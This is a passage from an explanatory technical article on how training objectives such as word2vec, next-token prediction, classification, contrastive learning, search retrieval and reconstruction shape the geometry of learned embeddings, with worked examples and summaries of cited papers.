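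Waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a year from an embedding. The probe's output must rise steadily with time, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate this, with more waves giving a closer fit. According to the theory, the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of components, and probes trained on 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 followed this pattern.

Karkada and colleagues compared these shapes with those in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the vector at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, as in the word embeddings. The maps of the states were also similar, both in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, which returns one vector per text. But only the overall shapes match, and Gemma's vectors also reflect how text is split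 into tokens. Its tokenizer splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors. For the states, the researchers left out Gemma's largest component because it mainly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest.

### Removing the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came only from how often months occur near one another, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting all 144 month–month entries of the table M* to zero, as if months met only by chance, while keeping the months' entries with the other words in a vocabulary of 25,000. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting sentences would also have changed some of the entries they kept.

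With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers left "May" out when computing the components because, as a verb, it has unrelated neighbours. The dot products between months even came close to the values the researchers had erased.

The circle survives because many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" the other way round. Suppose that each of the four seasons above has ten such words, which co-occur with the season names and with one another in the same 1, 0.4, 0.1 pattern. The two equal eigenvalues are then 9.9. Setting the 16 entries among the season names to zero lowers them only to 9.8 and shrinks the circle of season names from a radius of 0.67 to 0.62. The zeros also produce eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, but these eigenvalues are smaller in magnitude, so an embedding that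 keeps only the few largest directions drops those eigenvectors.

In a smaller test, the researchers built embeddings from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to zero, and recovered the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore the order of the months. Adding more helper words reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones.

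### King, queen and other analogies

Word2vec became famous for analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, though its training objective has no term for analogies. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain these analogies with a model in which each word is a list of attributes, such as royal or female, marked +1 if the word has the attribute and −1 if it doesn't. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor, independently of the others. In the simplest case, this factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s sets the size of the attribute's effect.

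PMI is a logarithm, so it turns the product of these factors into a sum. The logarithm of a factor equals a constant plus βab, where a and b are the two words' values for the attribute and

β = ½[log(1 + s) − log(1 − s)].

A set of vectors with one coordinate per attribute, equal to ±√β, reproduces this sum up to the constant. If s is 0.5 for gender and 0.8 for royalty, β is 0.55 and 1.10, and the vectors are

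man: (−0.74, −1.05)
woman: (0.74, −1.05)
king: (−0.74, 1.05)
queen: (0.74, 1.05)

"King" − "man" + "woman" is (0.74, 1.05), exactly the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is the same as from "king" to "queen" because gender affects co-occurrence in the same way whether or not a word is royal.

The logarithm matters because, without it, the product of the two factors contains an extra term for the combination of gender and royalty. This term adds a third coordinate, proportional to gender times royalty, which is −1 for "king" and "woman" and +1 for "man" and "queen". In that coordinate, king − man + woman equals −3, while "queen" is +1. In the model, such products have small eigenvalues if the attributes are weak, so they spoil analogies only once the embedding has enough dimensions to include them. Using Wikipedia counts and 19,544 analogies, Korchinski and colleagues found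 that vectors fitted to the logarithm did better than vectors fitted to the raw ratio.

Analogies in the model also survive random noise in the counts and the deletion of most of the vocabulary. They even survive the removal of the pairs that make up the analogy, such as "king" with "queen", a result earlier researchers had observed in real text. This is because, as with the months, every other word that is sensitive to gender or royalty carries the same information.

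Real words fit the attribute model only loosely. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, Lee and Verma, 2023) trains word vectors with a simple loss that pulls co-occurring words together and pushes others apart, and derives when four words form a parallelogram. For "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" to form one, each context word's share of the neighbours of "man" minus its share of the neighbours of "woman" must equal the same difference for "king" and "queen". If the differences are only proportional, the vectors from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are parallel but have unequal lengths. The differences for "prevent" and "preventing" are very close to proportional to those for "follow" and "following", while the differences for "guitar" and "string" are almost unrelated to those for "church" and "altar".

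Across a whole benchmark, the missing word was the nearest one to the sum for only 27% of analogies, so "king" and "queen" are an unusually good case. The figure was 65% among analogies that nearly met the condition for a parallelogram. The 27% isn't comparable with the 68% in the table above, which comes from another benchmark.

A word embedding can complete an analogy correctly even if the four words don't form an exact parallelogram. Karkada and colleagues found that the vector differences between pairs such as "went" and "going" share a direction, concentrated in a few of the leading eigenvectors, but that each pair also has its own random-looking remainder. Adding dimensions first captured more of the shared direction and later mostly added noise. Analogy accuracy can still stay high because the extra dimensions also spread the words out. "Tokyo" may remain the word nearest to Japan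 + Paris − France even when the sum misses it by more than before.

### Animals, plants and finer branches

Some meanings form a tree. For example, a bird is an animal, and an animal is an organism. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) took such trees from WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones. They found that M* again falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words.

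The three values from the seasons can show what follows. This time let the entry be 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for "flower" with "tree" and for "bird" with "fish", and 0.1 for any plant with any animal. For words in the order flower, tree, bird, fish, the eigenvectors are

The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.6, and (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 1.2. The eigenvectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) each have eigenvalue 0.6.

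After the constant list, the largest direction separates plants from animals, and later directions make finer distinctions. The words form a tree instead of a circle because each has one close neighbour, whereas each season had two. Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits come before finer ones in any regular binary tree where M* is positive and falls with distance. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) had derived a similar order for simple linear networks. These networks learn to distinguish animals from plants before they learn to distinguish birds from fish, because the first distinction accounts for more of the training data.

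The pattern appeared in word embeddings for many small trees from WordNet and in the readout matrix of Gemma 2B. Other researchers had argued that this geometry exists because a model should be able to change "bird" into "fish" without affecting whether the word means an animal. Nava and Wyart argue that co-occurrence alone produces roughly the same arrangement, so finding it is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies, though a language model might still use it. Their trees are tidier than language in general because they kept only words with one WordNet sense among the candidates and tested trees in which every branch splits in two. The fall-off with distance also holds only on average, and individual pairs deviate from it.

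### Where the theory stops

The exact solution depends on weighting all word pairs equally. Ordinary word2vec gives frequent pairs more weight, though its usual settings reduce the difference, and nobody has a general formula for the weighted problem. The theory of the months also assumes at first that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the M* computed from Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues weaken this assumption in an appendix. Their formulas give the right frequencies and relative sizes for the waves, but usually not the right overall scale.

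The loss also doesn't determine the individual coordinates, because it depends only on dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. Rotating the season embeddings by 45° in the plane of the circle would change winter's coordinates from (0.67, 0) to (0.47, 0.47) without changing the loss. This is one reason a single coordinate of a word2vec vector seldom has a clear meaning, even when the directions do.

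Ordinary word2vec has separate tables for centre and context words, which leaves the geometry still more freedom. Doubling every centre vector along one direction and halving every context vector along it would keep all the predictions the same but turn the circle of months into an ellipse. To get a definite shape, the theory assumes that the two tables start as rotated copies of each other, in which case training keeps them balanced. The circle therefore depends on how training starts as well as on the objective and the text.

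All these results concern embedding tables rather than context-dependent embeddings. (Karkada and colleagues note that the first steps of their method also apply to contrastive training on images, though a full solution would be harder.) "May" has a single entry in such a table, and its use as a verb pulls that entry away from the other months. Gemma's vector for "May" is also out of place when the prompt is just that word, and it stays out of place through all the layers. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer as the model uses the surrounding words, but counts of word pairs don't explain how the model does this.

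## What does next-token prediction make a language model represent?

Counts of word pairs ignore word order and everything outside a short window. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it. The readout uses only the last layer's vector at each position, but attention at later positions also uses the vectors in the layers below. Gradients from the loss on much later tokens therefore reach these lower-layer vectors, so training adjusts them to help predict later tokens as well as the next one.

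*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle forever. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point might see 01 or 10. After 01, the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 10, because the reader can't tell whether the 1 was the fixed digit or the random one. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, the digit after that must be 0 following 010 and 1 following 100. A summary of the past that treated 01 and 10 as the same would therefore give the right probabilities for the next digit but not for the one after it.

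A recurrent network carries a single vector from each token to the next. There is a theorem that if the network predicts the next token as well as possible at every step, this vector must contain all the information from the past that is relevant to predicting any later token. A transformer can also use information from earlier tokens through attention, so the theorem doesn't establish what its vectors contain. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the same information is present somewhere among the transformer's layers at each position.

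### Belief states

Suppose that a process with hidden states generates the text, as the machine above does with its three positions in the cycle. A belief state is the list of probabilities of these hidden states, given the tokens so far. (The term comes from statistics and doesn't imply that a network believes anything.) Write the belief state as a row vector η. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief state:

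η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of the token x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Someone has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. They pick one at random and keep tossing it. The belief about which coin they picked starts at (0.5, 0.5). After heads, multiplying by 0.9 and 0.1 gives (0.45, 0.05), and dividing by the sum gives (0.9, 0.1). If tails follows, multiplying by 0.1 and 0.9 gives (0.09, 0.09), so the belief returns to (0.5, 0.5). The summary doesn't need to keep anything about these two tosses, because together they don't help predict later ones.

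The order of the tosses starts to matter if the hidden state can change. If the person swaps the coins with a probability of 10% after each toss, heads leads to (0.82, 0.18), and tails after that leads to (0.37, 0.63). Tails followed by heads leads to (0.63, 0.37), because the latest toss is better evidence than the earlier one of which coin is now in use.

### A fractal predicted in advance

Shai and colleagues' main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in is a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each token moves the point according to Bayes' rule. Repeating these moves maps the triangle into itself many times, so the possible beliefs form a fractal, which the researchers could calculate before training a model.

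They then trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its 64-number last-layer vector for every possible input. They used linear regression to find the plane in this space that best matched the beliefs, and the vectors formed the predicted fractal on it. The pattern appeared gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell. It was also present when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every vector to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from arbitrary data.

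In Mess3, the next-token probabilities alone would produce much the same arrangement. A second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, distinguishes the two explanations. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which have the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented contexts differently even when they differed only in the probabilities of later tokens.

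This second geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector. The last layer's vector is used only to predict the next token, so it can lose distinctions that don't affect that prediction.

These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. The regression shows only that a linear map can recover the result of Bayes' rule, not that the network computes it. Good prediction doesn't require belief states to be linearly readable. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the XOR process perfectly without this property.

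### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule processes tokens one at a time, while attention processes them in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 handles this difference. Attention adds up one correction for each earlier token. The corrections point towards the corners of the belief triangle and shrink exponentially with the earlier token's distance from the current one, almost regardless of which tokens lie between them.

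For the swapped coins, adding up the separate effects of each toss gives the wrong probabilities. A heads on the latest toss raises the probability of the first coin by 0.32. A heads one toss earlier raises it by only 0.256, because the coins may have been swapped since. For heads then tails, the sum is 0.5 + 0.256 − 0.32 = 0.44, but the exact belief is 0.37. For two heads, the sum is 1.08, which is too high to be a probability, and the exact belief is 0.88. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the vectors just after attention form a different fractal from the beliefs, as expected from such sums, and that the non-linear layer after attention bends it into nearly the right shape.

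### Larger and messier processes

Prediction needs only a summary of the past information that is relevant to the future, and this summary may not be a set of hidden states as easy to name as those in these examples. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks on sequences that no process with finitely many ordinary hidden states can generate, but that the mathematics of a single quantum bit can describe with a few numbers. Both types of network learned this compact description on ordinary computers, while networks with random weights did not represent it. The trained networks' vectors matched the compact description better than they matched an approximation with ordinary hidden states.

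Belief states can also become very large. Ten independent coin games have 1,024 combinations of hidden coins, so a joint belief about all ten takes 1,023 numbers, while ten separate beliefs take only ten. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers learn a joint belief or separate ones. They ran five processes side by side and merged the five outputs into a single token, so the data did not show which parts came from which process. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, and five separate beliefs would vary in ten altogether. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations, and the five beliefs lay in subspaces at right angles to one another.

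The same happened in networks with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint belief. When the team linked the processes so that separate beliefs lost some information, the networks still learned the separate version first and added dimensions later. The prediction loss alone doesn't explain this preference, since the joint version would have predicted better. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that react to each other, and reports that linear probes recovered the beliefs about both with an R² of at least 0.992.

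The evidence is weaker for text that resembles ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text steered by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map from the best layer recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about that variable with an R² of 0.49. The map's top guess was the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. Vectors from a comparison model also allowed above-chance guesses, even though they fitted the beliefs poorly, so being able to guess the current state is not by itself evidence of belief geometry.

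### Why concepts become directions

For ordinary text, nobody can write down the hidden process, so other theories start from the readout. Softmax makes the log ratio of two words' probabilities a linear function of the embedding:

log(pⱼ/pₖ) = (wⱼ − wₖ) · h

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyzes how gradient descent changes the readout vectors when the context embeddings stay fixed and the training data can be fitted exactly. In the training text, "She is excellent at her role as a" might be followed by "doctor" or "lawyer", but never by "run". The log ratio of the predicted probabilities of "doctor" and "lawyer" settles at its value in the training text. Softmax can't output a probability of exactly zero for "run", so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the logits of possible and impossible words widens. The readout vectors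 therefore grow without limit, in the direction that gives the widest gap for their length.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that both effects turn concepts into directions. In their model of language, each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of them. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal and leaves its gender open. Suppose that the odds of female to male don't depend on the other concepts, as is true when concepts are independent. Then a well-trained model has

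(w_queen − w_king) · h = (w_woman − w_man) · h

for every context embedding h that leaves gender open. The two differences can disagree only at right angles to all these embeddings.

Contexts that do settle gender have a similar effect through the growing part. If the embedding is (1, 0) for contexts that require a female word and (0, 1) for those that require a male one, a difference v = (v₁, v₂), such as w_queen − w_king, has to make v₁ large and v₂ very negative. Jiang and colleagues use the simplified loss exp(−v₁) + exp(v₂). The table shows gradient descent with tiny steps for two differences that start at right angles to each other.

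| Training time | w_queen − w_king | w_woman − w_man | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | 90° |
| 1 | (2.13, −0.69) | (0.69, −1.31) | 44° |
| 10 | (2.86, −2.40) | (2.40, −2.54) | 7° |
| 100 | (4.68, −4.62) | (4.62, −4.63) | 0.5° |

Both approach the direction (1, −1). The starting values remain but become negligible as the vectors grow. The words align because the same contexts separate both pairs, so this account, like the co-occurrence theory, explains the alignment without a term for analogies in the loss.

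The proof keeps the context embeddings fixed, but real training changes them. In simulations that trained both sets of vectors, linear directions still emerged, even when the concepts depended on one another in randomly chosen ways. Jiang and colleagues also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in Meta's LLaMA-2. The assumption that every word is one exact combination of binary concepts is still a large simplification.

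### Which directions come first

Jiang and colleagues assume the concepts at the outset, whereas Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derive them from a table. The table has a 1 where a word follows a context in the training text and a 0 where it doesn't, and they subtract each column's average. As training continues, one part of the logits keeps growing and comes to dominate, and that part depends only on which words follow each context, not on how often they do.

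Singular value decomposition writes such a table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has one number per word, one per context and a singular value for its strength. Take the words "dog", "trout", "tulip" and "oak". One context allows both animals, another allows both plants, and four more each allow a single word ("The organism that has fur is a…"). The patterns across the words are

| Singular value | dog | trout | tulip | oak |
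|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Multiplying each pattern by the square root of its singular value gives the word embeddings, up to a rotation. "Dog" is at (0.66, 0.71, 0) and "trout" at (0.66, −0.71, 0). The contexts have coordinates in the same space, and the fur context is at (0.38, 0.71, 0). Its dot product is 0.75 with "dog" and −0.25 with each of the other three words, the same values as in the centred table.

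Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the earlier solution for linear networks to show that patterns with larger singular values, such as the first one here, develop faster when the loss is squared error.

They call every pattern a concept but stress that many have no meaning to people. One reason is that singular values can be equal, as the last two are in the example. The decomposition can then equally well use the pattern (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which groups dogs with tulips. In their own example, human categories correspond to combinations of signs. The first pattern marks animals, adding the second marks mammals, and adding a third narrows the group to cats.

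The theory assumes that the network can place each context's embedding anywhere, independently of the others, that there are at least as many dimensions as words, and that training continues almost indefinitely. A real transformer computes its context embeddings with shared weights, has far fewer dimensions than tokens, and is trained for much less time. The patterns are therefore a guide to what the loss favours, but the architecture may prevent the network from reaching it.

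### The readout learns too

The readout starts out random and develops alongside the embeddings during training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracks this in Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. Pythia's readout reorganises most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. By about the same time, in the smallest Pythia model studied, probes could recognise all 35 broad word categories tested, such as animals, from the readout vectors. The timing was similar in OLMo-2-7B, but there it did not stand out statistically.

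Embeddings can contain information before the readout reflects it. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". By training step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a linear probe on the embeddings could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's choice between the two verb forms was still at chance, and so was every readout He and colleagues took from an intermediate snapshot. This fits the earlier example of "cat" and "dog", where the embeddings separated while the readout stayed the same.

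The researchers tested whether the readout's speed matters by training small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and narrowed the gap between what a probe could find and what the model's outputs expressed. The final losses were almost equal. Each setting had only one run, and the models had 31 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones. But it is a reason not to infer from a model's wrong answers early in training that its embeddings lack the relevant information.

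### Orbits without Newton

Shai and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on solar systems simulated with Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

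Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further on small amounts of data about a new quantity, the gravitational force on a planet, to see how it would extrapolate. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have learned this easily, but this model's predictions were poor. They also searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces and got a different one for each sample of solar systems, including one where force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time. Part of the gap may come from that extra information, because a planet's own mass affects the force on it but barely affects its orbit.

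The same team tested a simpler world, in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. All three moves are legal from each of the middle positions. The transformer's top prediction was always legal, but after further training on new tasks it tended to treat positions with the same legal moves alike. The team found the same tendency in models trained on the board game Othello. The transformer's vectors could still distinguish the middle positions, as the belief-state results would suggest, since those positions have different futures. A regression tests whether a distinction is present in the vectors, while further training tests whether the model readily uses it for something else. A recurrent network did much better than the transformer on the five positions, perhaps because it has to store the walker's position in a single vector and has no direct access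 to earlier moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token, so neighbouring bins started with unrelated vectors, as "motel" and "hotel" do. A linear probe on the trained model's embedding table recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise to compute distances well. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simplified orbits, using the coordinates themselves as input, and varied how many past positions the model could use.

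| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The vectors encode Newton's forces in a form that a linear probe can read when the model is given two positions of a planet, but they encode Kepler's ellipse when it is given 100. Physicists regard the ellipse as the less fundamental description, but it makes long-range predictions more accurate because a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Without noise, two positions would in principle determine the ellipse, so the two descriptions can contain the same information in different forms.

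Accurate prediction therefore guarantees less than Sutskever's remark suggests. The last embedding must distinguish contexts with different next-token probabilities, and the information needed for later predictions must remain available, either in the vectors or in the earlier tokens that attention can reach. The loss is the same whether a network tracks a force or an ellipse, as long as both give the same predictions.

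## How do other training objectives shape embeddings?

Next-token prediction is classification in which each token in the vocabulary is a class. Most contexts have several possible next tokens, and contexts that share some of them tend to get related embeddings. Training on labelled photographs produces a very different geometry, because each photograph usually has only one correct label.

### Classification and neural collapse

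An image classifier minimises the same cross-entropy loss as a language model, with K labels in place of the vocabulary. The loss rewards the network for keeping information that separates the labels, but not for keeping differences between images with the same label.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image network on seven standard datasets and continued long after the networks had classified nearly every training image correctly. In this late phase, they found a pattern they call neural collapse. The last-layer embeddings of each class converged on a single point, the class mean. The class means became equally distant from their overall average and spread out at equal angles around it. Each class's readout vector came to point in the direction from that average to the class mean,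 so the network in effect assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean.

The angle follows from a short calculation. If K vectors have length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). Neural collapse reaches this minimum, so for three classes the cosine is −0.5, an angle of 120°. For ten classes the angle is 96.4°, and for a thousand it is barely more than 90°.

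The gradient Wᵀ(p − q) shows why a class contracts. Suppose three readout vectors lie 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and two images of the first class have embeddings (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4). The first image is closer to the second class than to the third, so the second class pushes it away harder. The reverse is true for the other image. After a step of size 1, the embeddings are at (1.48, 0.31) and (1.48, −0.31), which are further out and closer together. This gradient doesn't shrink differences in directions that the readout ignores, but weight decay, which Papyan and colleagues used, can.

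At full collapse, a probe on the last layer could not distinguish poodles from huskies among the training images of a class called "dog". Similarities between classes disappear too. If "husky", "malamute" and "teapot" are separate classes, all three are equally far apart, unlike the words in the earlier tree of plants and animals.

Networks in ordinary use rarely collapse fully. Papyan and colleagues gave every class the same number of images and left out the random image alterations that are common in training. Collapse is also gradual and, according to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), begins before the network has fitted all its training data. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) measures the effective dimension of embeddings, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components.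 Ten fully collapsed classes of equal size have an effective dimension of 9. Eleven networks that Yadav trained on ten classes for 50 passes through the data had values between 1.9 and 4.2, so most of their variance lay in a few directions.

Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images kept improving as the training images collapsed. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the embeddings of new images don't collapse in the same way. It also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data coincided with worse results on new images and new tasks. The worse results on new tasks are easy to understand when those tasks depend on distinctions within the old classes.

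### Contrastive objectives

A contrastive objective needs no labels, only pairs of inputs that belong together. For images, a program usually makes the pair by altering one photograph twice, for instance by cropping it in two places. The two results are called views, and the alterations are called augmentations. The most common loss, InfoNCE, asks the network to pick out the true partner y of a view x from a list of candidates yⱼ:

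L = −log [exp(s(x, y)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, yⱼ)/τ)]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and the temperature τ is a small positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The other candidates usually come from the rest of the batch. This is again softmax cross-entropy, with the candidates' embeddings in place of the readout vectors.

Bayes' rule gives the optimum. The true partner comes from the distribution p(y|x) and the others come from p(y), so the probability that candidate j is the true one is proportional to p(yⱼ|x)/p(yⱼ). Softmax outputs these probabilities when

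s(x, y)/τ = log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] + c(x),

where c(x) can be any number that doesn't depend on y. The first term is the PMI of the two views, as in word2vec. For images, however, the people who choose the augmentations decide which views occur together.

The table shows how often two views form a pair, relative to chance, for four equally common photographs: a red ball, a blue ball, a red cube and a blue cube. In the first case, the program crops the photographs but leaves both shape and colour visible. In the second, it also recolours each view red or blue at random.

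| Views | Cropping only | Cropping and recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball, red ball | 4 | 2 |
| Red ball, blue ball | 0 | 2 |
| Red ball, red cube | 0 | 0 |

With recolouring, the optimal score of any view is the same for a red ball as for a blue one. Let d be the difference between the embeddings of the two balls, and let every embedding have length 1, so that cosine similarity is a dot product. Then d has a dot product of zero with every embedding, including those of the two balls. Subtracting one of these two equations from the other gives d · d = 0, so the two balls have the same embedding. (The zeros in the table make some optimal scores minus infinity. The argument is exact if mismatched pairs occur at least occasionally.)

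This is a stronger guarantee than next-token prediction gives. In the earlier example, "dog" could stay at a distance from "cat" forever, because the gap between them didn't affect the readout's output. A contrastive loss uses the embedding of one view as the readout for the other, so a leftover difference in colour changes the scores and raises the loss. The result applies to the layer where the loss compares embeddings.

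When a network is trained to match two crops of the same photograph, one crop may show a dog's head and the other its paws. Their embeddings can match only if they leave out which part is visible, where it was in the photograph and how large it was. Anything that both crops reveal, such as the breed, remains useful for matching. The crops also tend to have similar colours, so without recolouring, the network can match many pairs by colour alone. Recolouring prevents this, but it also removes the colour difference between a ripe tomato and an unripe one.

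*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes augmentations as specifying what is uninformative, unlike classification labels, which specify what is informative. Augmentations that make small changes to colour or brightness usually help with natural images because many tasks don't depend on those changes.

### Search embeddings

A language model's last-layer vector is a poor guide to relevance. "The capital of France is" and "The Louvre is a museum in" should have similar vectors because "Paris" is a likely next word for both, but a question and the passage that answers it may continue differently, so their vectors may differ. To build a search model, developers therefore retrain a language model on pairs of queries and relevant passages. The model reduces each text to one vector, usually of length 1, and the InfoNCE loss compares each query with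 its own passage and with the other passages in the batch. The gradient passes back through the whole model, so all its layers can change. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding, from 2025, is a language model retrained with a version of this loss, and it uses the vector at a marker placed after the text.

The training pairs determine which passages count as relevant to a query. Suppose a query has similarity 0.6 with the relevant passage, 0.5 with a near miss (a passage on the same topic that doesn't answer it), and 0.1 with an unrelated passage. With τ = 0.1, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The loss therefore pushes the near miss away from the query about 55 times as strongly as the unrelated passage. The model learns most from near misses, and if a batch contains none, it can do well by recognising only the topic.

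One vector per passage also has a geometric limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider n documents and require that, for every possible set of k documents, some query ranks exactly that set first. Each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. They prove that the number of dimensions d must then satisfy

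d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. Two different sets each contain a document that the other lacks. One query must score the first of these documents higher by 2γ, and the other query must do the reverse, which is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of vectors of length 1 fit into d dimensions at that spacing, at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ.

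With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, a million documents need at least 52 dimensions for sets of ten, 425 for sets of a hundred and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions. These minimums depend on the required gap in scores. Without a required gap, about 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents, but the construction needs unlimited numerical precision. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025), which applies the same construction to databases of facts, leaves open whether gradient descent can find such a solution.

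To see what gradient descent can achieve, the researchers trained the vectors themselves on the correct answers, without text or a language model. For sets of two documents out of 100, the theorem requires four dimensions, but training needed more than 18.

They also wrote a test called LIMIT, in which each document lists things a person likes and each query asks who likes a particular thing. Two documents are relevant to each query. In the full test, with 50,000 documents, Qwen3 Embedding placed 4.8% of the relevant documents among its first hundred results. The best single-vector model reached 18.9%, and BM25, an older method that matches keywords, reached 93.6%.

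Models can score poorly even when their vectors have enough dimensions, so these scores don't show that the models had reached the dimension limit. A smaller version of the test has only 46 documents, which make 1,035 pairs. The theorem requires three dimensions for these pairs, and directly trained vectors needed 12. Qwen3 Embedding has 4,096 dimensions but found only 19% of the relevant documents in its first two results. The researchers also retrained another search model on about 2,000 similar examples that did not include the test's attributes. It then found at most 2.8% of the relevant documents in its first ten results. After training on the test queries, it found at least 98%. Its vectors could therefore represent the answers, but training on other examples did not teach it to do so. Training on ordinary search pairs probably does little to make a model encode every item on a long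 list.

Keyword matching handles synonyms poorly. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 documents and the queries together and answered every query correctly. It did not have to compress each document into one vector before seeing the query.

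### Reconstruction

An autoencoder learns without labels or pairs. An encoder f computes an embedding of an image, a decoder g tries to restore the image from it, and the loss is the squared error over all pixels:

L = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Leaving a property out of the embedding increases the reconstruction error by the amount of variation in pixel values that the property accounts for. The brightness of a large sky affects thousands of pixels, while the shape of a beak affects a few dozen, so a small embedding should keep the sky's brightness first. If the encoder and decoder are linear, the optimal embedding keeps exactly the leading principal components of the pixels.

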